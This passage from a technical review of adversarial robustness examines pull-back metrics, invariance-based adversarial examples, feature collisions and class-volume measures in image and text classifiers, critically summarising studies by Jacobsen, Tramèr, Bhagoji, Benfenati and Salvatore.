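A zero first-order response rules out a change of class in the linear model, but it doesn't guarantee any safe distance for the real network. By the paper's theorem, a zero response rules out a change of class in the network only when r(η), the largest error of the linear score within the budget η, is smaller than the margin γ. For the map t³ with a margin of 0.001, the error is η³, so the input is safe for budgets below 0.1. If the score is a million times t³, the first-order response at 0 is still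 zero, but the input is safe only for budgets below 0.001.

The phrase also doesn't cover invariance errors. A financial classifier whose score doesn't depend on the word "not" would give "profits did not fall" and "profits did fall" the same score. A guarantee that removing "not" can't change its prediction would be valid at any distance, but the classifier would be wrong about one of the sentences.

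The reference embedding has null directions too. If the classifier's output changes along one of them, the ratio of its change to the reference embedding's change is infinite. This could be a real attack, or a change in meaning that the reference embedding misses. If neither output changes, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's experiments add a small constant to the reference metric's diagonal, which makes this ratio zero. A change in meaning that affects neither output would then look safe.

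These null directions are very common in the experiments, which represent each token position (a word or part of a word) by a weight for every entry in a vocabulary of 30,522. A text of 20 tokens therefore has 610,440 weights. The reference embedding, Sentence-BERT, has only 384 outputs, so at least 610,056 independent directions are null. The representation in the classifier, FinBERT, has 768 values. If its Jacobian has a rank above 384, some of the reference's null directions must change that representation, and the ratio has no finite maximum. The experiments mostly use 32 random directions, and the reference metric can be invertible when restricted to these, but the null directions still exist outside them.

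### Pulling back from the logits or the probabilities

Using the logits instead of the features can remove false alarms. In the example with features (x₁, 10x₂), the gradient of the logit gap is (1, 0), so the metric of the gap is diag(1, 0) and the alarm along x₂ disappears.

The FinBERT experiments suggest that such false alarms could be large in real networks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compared the largest squared movement of the representation with the largest squared movement in the direction the final layer uses. The median ratio was about 112 for the continuous word weights and about 30 for coordinates built from generated paraphrases, compared with a ratio of 100 in the toy example.

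Ratios of this size can occur without anything unusual about FinBERT. With 32 input directions and a 768-dimensional representation, squared movement would average at most 1/24 of the maximum if the final layer pointed in a random direction.

But moving to a later layer makes the metric more degenerate. With 3,072 input dimensions, 512 features leave at least 2,560 null directions, ten logits at least 3,062 and ten probabilities at least 3,063. Tron and colleagues note that moving along a null curve of the input-space Fisher metric doesn't change the network's output. Inputs with identical features also have identical logits and probabilities, because the final layer computes both from the features, so moving to a later layer can't reveal inputs that the feature map has merged.

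Comparing the two metrics can help locate an invariance error. If an input change that alters the true class moves the features but not the logits, retraining the final layer may be enough. If the features don't move however large the input change is, the feature map itself has to change.

### Restricting the metric to chosen directions

A developer who knows which input changes should matter can put these directions into the columns of a matrix V and calculate VᵀGV, which measures feature movement only for combinations of those changes. A small value is good if the changes preserve the true class and bad if they alter it. In the network that leaves out x₂, the value along x₂ is zero, which is a warning sign if the developer knows that x₂ affects the true class.

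Restricting the inputs can also make volume measures usable again. In the linear example with three inputs, keeping only the first two gives the matrix [10 5; 5 5], whose determinant is 25. A small patch spanned by these two directions therefore grows in area by a factor of √25 = 5.

With one more piece of information, a restricted metric can rule out nearby collisions. Suppose that at x, every step of length 1 in the chosen directions moves the features by at least m to first order, and that J changes by at most K per unit of distance, measured in the spectral norm. For a change δ in the chosen directions,

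‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≥ m‖δ‖ − ½K‖δ‖²

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is between zero and 2m/K, so no input within that distance of x can collide with it. For the circle map, m and K are both 1, which rules out collisions within a distance of 2. The nearest collision is 6.28 away. For the straight line, K is zero, so there are no collisions at any distance. The bound can distinguish these two maps because it includes K, which describes how J changes, while the metric contains no information about that change. For t³ at zero, m is zero, so the bound doesn't rule out collisions at any distance.

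Choosing the directions is difficult because the changes that would turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 depend on the image, and the network's derivatives don't identify them. We could choose them with a reference embedding, but it has null directions of its own.

### Measuring finite steps

Running the network at x and x + δ gives the actual movement of the features, whatever the derivative at x is. The table shows this movement for three of the maps. The movement doesn't depend on the starting point for the line and the circle, and it is measured from zero for the cubic map.

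| Step length | Line, (t, 0) | Circle, (cos t, sin t) | Cubic, t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09996 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.99 | 27 |
| 6.28 (2π) | 6.28 | 0 | 248 |

A step of length 1 is enough to show that the cubic map isn't flat, but finding the collision on the circle takes a step of almost exactly the right length. With thousands of input dimensions, the step must also be in the right direction.

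Finite steps matter for text because real paraphrases can be far outside the range where the linear approximation is accurate. For FinBERT, the predicted and actual changes in the score agreed closely up to a budget of about 0.03. In a separate test, none of the generated paraphrases was within a budget of about 0.25. The two tests used different coordinates, so the comparison is only rough.

Taking a finite step doesn't help with the network that leaves out x₂. It confirms that the features stay the same, but someone still has to check whether the true class has changed.

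### Searching for collisions directly

A direct search keeps the original input x fixed and changes another input x′ to make the features match. It minimises

D(x′) = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

whose gradient is 2J(x′)ᵀ(h(x′) − h(x)). The search needs a constraint or a distant starting point, because otherwise it can simply return to x. A natural choice is to start from an input of another class and keep x′ close enough to it that the true class doesn't change.

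On the circle, with x = 1, a search that starts at 5 moves up to the collision at 7.28, but one that starts at 3 moves back to 1 and finds no collision. A search that starts at 4.14, exactly halfway round the circle, has a gradient of zero although the features are as far apart as possible. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the map is injective, and uninformative gradients can stop this search as they stop an attack.

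The features of x′ don't have to match those of x exactly. The prediction is certain to stay the same if the features of x′ are closer to those of x than the nearest decision boundary in feature space is. For example, with two classes, a logit margin of 2 at x and weight vectors that are 4 apart, the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 away, so any x′ whose features are less than 0.5 from those of x gets the same class.

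The FinBERT experiments searched for paraphrases that change the prediction, not for collisions, but they illustrate that a failed search proves little. With 4 candidate paraphrases per sentence, the search succeeded on up to 11% of sentences. With 25 candidates it succeeded on 31%, and with all available candidates, usually about 35, on 39%. The linear model predicted that about 97% were vulnerable. The search probably missed some vulnerable sentences, because its success rate was still rising with the number of candidates, but the linear model also overestimates vulnerability. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to each.

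## Experiments on inputs that networks cannot tell apart

Many different images must share the same logits, which is a fault only if some of them belong to different classes. To check this, researchers have searched for images that get the same logits from a trained network, and in some studies they asked people to label the images.

### Changing an image while its logits stay fixed

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that makes the search easy. Their network is invertible, so it has as many outputs as inputs, and running it backwards gives the image that produces any chosen output. A few of the outputs are the logits, and the classifier ignores the others, which the paper calls nuisance variables. The attack combines two images:

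1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its nuisance variables.
3. Join the two sets of values and run the network backwards.

The resulting image had exactly the same logits as A, so the network gave it A's class with the same confidence. But it looked like B, both for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs. The network wasn't unusually weak, as its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

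The team also changed the nuisance variables gradually from A's values to B's. The logits are constant along this path, so it is a null curve, even though the image changes from one digit to another.

An ordinary ResNet-152 had the same fault. It can't be run backwards, so the team used gradient descent to find images with nearly the same logits as image A. The evidence for all these networks is a set of example images, with no human labels and no success rate.

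The final image can also count as a sensitivity-based adversarial example, because it looks like B but gets A's class. As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, the type of error depends on which image we start from. If the final image is close to B, large derivatives of the logits at B might reveal the vulnerability, even though every derivative along the path from A is zero.

### Why training permits this invariance

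Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the label y, the logits z_s and the nuisance variables z_n of an invertible network,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information about the label that the nuisance variables z_n add once the logits are known. Training with cross-entropy increases the information about the label in the logits. Once the logits determine the label on the training data, the last term is zero and the loss provides no incentive to use further evidence, even if z_n contains a second, independent indication of the class.

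In one experiment, each training digit had an added pixel whose position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. An invertible network misclassified 57.1% of them. Both networks had relied on the pixel and largely ignored the shape of the digit.

They proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while the main network learns to prevent this. With this loss, the invertible network's error rate fell to 34.7%. Changing an ordinary digit's nuisance variables then altered its style but not its class. The new training also included a term that fits a probability distribution to the nuisance variables, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second classifier. The pixel experiment shows that cross-entropy permits excessive invariance. But the team planted the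 shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the invariance in ordinary networks is due to cross-entropy.

### Robust networks and digits that change class

The changes in these experiments had no size limit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) objected that an attack without a limit is trivial if only the predicted class has to stay the same. To attack an image of a 3, one could present any 8 that the network already mistakes for a 3. They therefore looked for small changes that alter the true class, continuing work they had begun in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019).

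The method doesn't use the network under test. For each handwritten digit, it rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other classes and finds one that closely matches the original. It then moves the original toward this target in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ version changes each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ₀ version limits the number of changed pixels by copying from the target only the groups of pixels that seem to matter for the class. Its successful examples changed 26 of 784 pixels on average.

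Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The most common human label changed for 55 of 100 images with the ℓ₀ method, 21 with the ℓ∞ method at 0.3, and 37 at 0.4. The team also edited 50 digits by hand, and these edits succeeded on 88% of images at 0.4. The 2020 paper reports that at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for the 55 images, but under that rule its counts add up to 107 out of 100. The 2019 paper reports 48 images under the 70% rule, so 55 is probably the count by plurality.

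The table compares ordinary robust accuracy with agreement between networks and people on the images whose human label changed. All figures are percentages. ABS and Binary-ABS are published defences that use a generative model of each class.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Agreement, ℓ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0 | 33 | 51 | 80 |
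| ABS | 8 | 14 | 18 | 58 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 | 8 | 47 |
| Adversarial training at ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92 | 0 | 16 | 56 |

At a budget of 0.3, the two networks with the highest robust accuracy did not recognise the new class of any image. However, there are only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The result also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 study agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ₀ images and none of the ℓ∞ images, which is no better than the adversarially trained network.

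In a better-controlled experiment, Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks of the same design and varied only the ℓ∞ budget, from 0 to 0.4. As the budget increased, robust accuracy rose, but the networks agreed less often with people on the altered images. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

They also tested a network with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. On the 100 automatically altered images at 0.4, its prediction matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. If a change within the guaranteed distance turns a 3 into a 5, the network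 still predicts 3 and is wrong.

### How a better sensitivity score can hide a worse error

Neither study measured local slopes. But adversarial training generally makes slopes gentler, so a developer who chose the least sensitive of these networks could easily end up with one that makes more invariance errors.

The 2019 paper includes a case where this must happen. A classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Its derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so it gets a perfect score on a Jacobian measure. The preprocessing changes typical digits very little, because most of their pixels are already close to black or white. Yet an attacker can turn a 1 into a faint but readable 4 by raising some black pixels to just below 0.5, and the two images are identical after thresholding.

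Local sensitivity measures can mislead even when the gradients are accurate. Tramèr and colleagues describe a task in which an input x₁, equal to 0.5 or −0.5, determines the true class. Another input x₂, equal to 1 or −1, has the same sign as x₁ in nearly all the data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is right on nearly every example, and no ℓ∞ change smaller than 1 alters its prediction. Dividing margin by slope gives a distance of 1 for this classifier and 0.5 for the correct one, which uses x₁. The measure therefore rates the wrong classifier as twice as robust, although changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 alters the true class and leaves that classifier's prediction the same.

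Digits may contain similar clues. The number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in the standard dataset and is hard to change with a small ℓ∞ perturbation, but it doesn't determine whether a digit is an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but networks also trained to resist large changes still agreed less than an undefended network did.

### Where the true class changes

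This argument depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. A budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for colour images, so the digit results don't show that defences at 8/255 make networks ignore real changes of class. For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print and changes of 25/255 misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. They did not run their own labelling study on photographs.

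They argue theoretically that no single radius suits every change. Suppose the nearest image of another class is 0.3 away from x, while a harmless change of style has size 0.5. If a network's prediction is constant up to a distance of 0.4 from x, it must misclassify the other image. If it is constant only up to 0.2, the guarantee doesn't cover the change of style. A perfect classifier would still handle both images correctly, so the limit comes from the training objective. Replacing the norm doesn't easily solve this, because they prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself.

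People may also disagree about the true class. In the 2019 study, 18 of the 100 ℓ₀ images had no label that 70% of people accepted. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that one of their photographs, in which a strawberry replaces a tennis ball, is ambiguous because the original contains both objects.

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, studies pairs of inputs that a person cannot tell apart in a given context. He argues that there is no evidence that norms or other distances on smooth spaces fully describe such pairs. Two images that differ only where nobody looks may have very different pixel values but still be indistinguishable to a viewer.

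Being indistinguishable also isn't transitive. Under Weber's law, people notice a difference between two stimuli only if it exceeds a fixed fraction of their size. If that fraction is 10%, people can't distinguish a brightness of 100 from 108, or 108 from 116, but they can distinguish 100 from 116. Chains of such pairs connect the whole range, so any classifier with two classes must put some indistinguishable pair into different classes. Kamberov calls such a classification problem not well defined. He proposes a different distance, based on the number of links in the shortest chain between two inputs.

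This example is weaker evidence against metrics than it may seem. Two brightnesses are indistinguishable exactly when their logarithms differ by less than log 1.1, which is a fixed threshold on an ordinary distance. Being within a fixed distance isn't a transitive relation either. Kamberov shows that the neighbourhoods of indistinguishable stimuli don't generate the topology of any metric, but this doesn't prevent a metric and a threshold from identifying the indistinguishable pairs.

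The pull-back metric still describes the network despite his objection, because it doesn't depend on what people notice. But the objection undermines the assumption that every image within a fixed distance looks the same to a person. The Weber example also suggests that the true class may have no exact boundary. If so, invariance-based examples are convincing only when most people clearly see a new class.

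### Feature maps that merge two classes

Adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect on internal representations. Engstrom and colleagues (2019), cited by Tramèr and colleagues, found it hard to make two images from different classes produce the same logits in robust networks. The two results are compatible because a constant prediction doesn't require constant logits, and the search for matching logits had no limit on the size of the change.

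Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, connect collisions to robustness. Suppose an attacker can change two images from different classes, each by at most ε, so that the altered images have the same features. Any final layer will then give both altered images the same label, so it must misclassify at least one of them.

The smallest such ε is the collision budget of the pair. For an injective feature map, it is half the distance between u and v, because the two altered images must be identical. For a linear map, it is half the distance that remains after removing the map's null directions. For example, if h(x₁, x₂) = x₁, u = (0, 0) and v = (0.2, 5), half the distance between the points is 2.5, but the collision budget is 0.1 because h ignores x₂. Unlike the Jacobian, the collision budget doesn't depend on the scale of the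 features.

ReLUs can also lower the collision budget. The paper gives an example with two input coordinates, each passing through its own ReLU. The points (1, 4) and (9, −5) are about 12.04 apart, so without the ReLUs the budget would be 6.02. With them, each point needs to move only 5 for both to have the features (4, 0), the first to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5).

For larger ReLU networks, the algorithm searches for collisions as follows:

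1. Start by moving both images to their midpoint, which is always a collision.
2. Keep the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs fixed, so that the network is linear, and solve a convex optimisation problem for the smallest collision budget.
3. Check whether switching a ReLU on or off could lower the budget further. If so, switch it and return to step 2.

The search always stops, but it may not find the smallest budget. It still found far more collisions than a modified version of the gradient attack APGD.

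The results form a graph, with a link between every pair of images whose collision budget is within the attacker's budget. Let q_u and q_v be the probabilities that a classifier gives to the correct classes of u and v under the worst allowed changes. For a linked pair,

q_u + q_v ≤ 1

Minimising the average loss under all these constraints gives a lower bound on the loss that holds for any final layer. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) had applied the same approach directly to the images, without a feature map. For a single linked pair, the average loss is lowest when each image's correct class gets a probability of 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Missing a collision removes a constraint, which can weaken the bound but cannot invalidate it.

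Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the bounds for two-class problems with handwritten digits and clothing images, using ℓ₂ budgets from 2 to 6. In a small fully connected network, the bound rose after the first linear layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 300 values, and rose considerably again after the first ReLU layer. Halving or quartering the layers' width made the features less robust. A linear convolutional layer with more outputs than inputs did not raise the bound. Adversarial training gave lower bounds than ordinary training, but larger training budgets brought smaller gains and sometimes made a layer less robust.

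Perturbations at the upper end of this range may change an image's true class. Switching 25 pixels from black to white is an ℓ₂ change of 5, and Tramèr and colleagues found that changing about that many pixels was enough to alter the human label of many digits. At such budgets, part of the bound may reflect ambiguous images, which is why Bhagoji and colleagues compare it with the bound for the images themselves.

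The method can also miss serious weaknesses, so a low bound doesn't show that a network is robust. An injective map adds nothing to the bound, even if it brings two classes so close together that no practical final layer could separate them.

The paper also explains why the features of an image aren't enough to determine its vulnerability. Suppose the only feature of a point in the plane is the angle of the line from the origin to it, so two points on the same ray have the same feature. With a budget of 1, an attacker can change the angle by up to 30 degrees if the point is 2 from the origin, but only by about 6 degrees if it is 10 away. No score computed from the feature alone, including the logit margin, can show which point is more fragile.

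### Following equivalence classes in transformers

The collision search compares chosen pairs of inputs, and its framework doesn't cover attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. The null-curve walk from the previous section needs only one starting input, and *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies it to transformers. The models are a vision transformer that classifies digits and two versions of the language model BERT, one that detects hate speech and one that fills in missing words.

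The algorithm can't move between words in small steps, so it moves through the embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text or image patches. A second algorithm leaves the equivalence class by following eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues instead of those with eigenvalues of zero. The user can restrict either algorithm to selected words or patches and then convert the final embeddings back into text or an image.

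The same eigenvalues give a sensitivity map. In a sentence that BERT classified as offensive, the words with high values included "politicians" and "corrupt". When the other BERT model filled a gap with "ham", the most influential words were "pizza" and "cheese".

The default step length, 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the metric, may be too large to stay in one equivalence class. For the earlier example x₁² + x₂² at (1, 0), the step is 0.5, which raised the output from 1 to 1.25. How far the output drifts depends on curvature, which λ doesn't measure. The algorithm also moves the final point to the nearest valid embedding, which may change the output again. To confirm an invariance error, a researcher would have to run the decoded text or image through the network and ask people whether its true class has changed.

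### How many directions a class occupies

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies much larger sets of inputs. For each class, the set contains every image to which a network assigns that class with probability above 0.9. These images can have different features or logits, so the set is broader than an equivalence class.

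To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class probability until it passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples spread across. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Equal variance in k directions and none in the others gives a ratio of k.

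The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, which matches images with text, it was more than 135,000, and it was about the same for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

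Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower participation ratio. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. In these networks, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios sometimes looked like a recognisable dog, horse or deer, while nearly all other samples looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because each class fills nearly all of image space, so every image is close to every class. They support this with a model that treats a class as an ellipsoid. In the model, the expected distance from a random point to the ellipsoid shrinks as the ellipsoid's dimension grows. In trained networks, the distance from noise to the class was also smaller when the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was higher.

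But the sampling method could produce this pattern by itself. A network's output changes continuously, so every image in the set is surrounded by a small ball of images that also exceed 0.9, and the set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every network. The participation ratio instead describes the samples, which begin as noise that varies equally in every direction. If a tiny change passes the threshold, the samples are still almost pure noise and the ratio must be close to 3,072. A high ratio may therefore mean only that the network is very sensitive around noise images.

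The fixed threshold of 90% confidence may also exaggerate the difference between networks. On correctly classified test images, robust networks typically have a confidence of 60% to 70%, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%. The threshold is therefore stricter for a robust network and may require a more typical image of the class. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence would show how much of the correlation with robust accuracy remains.
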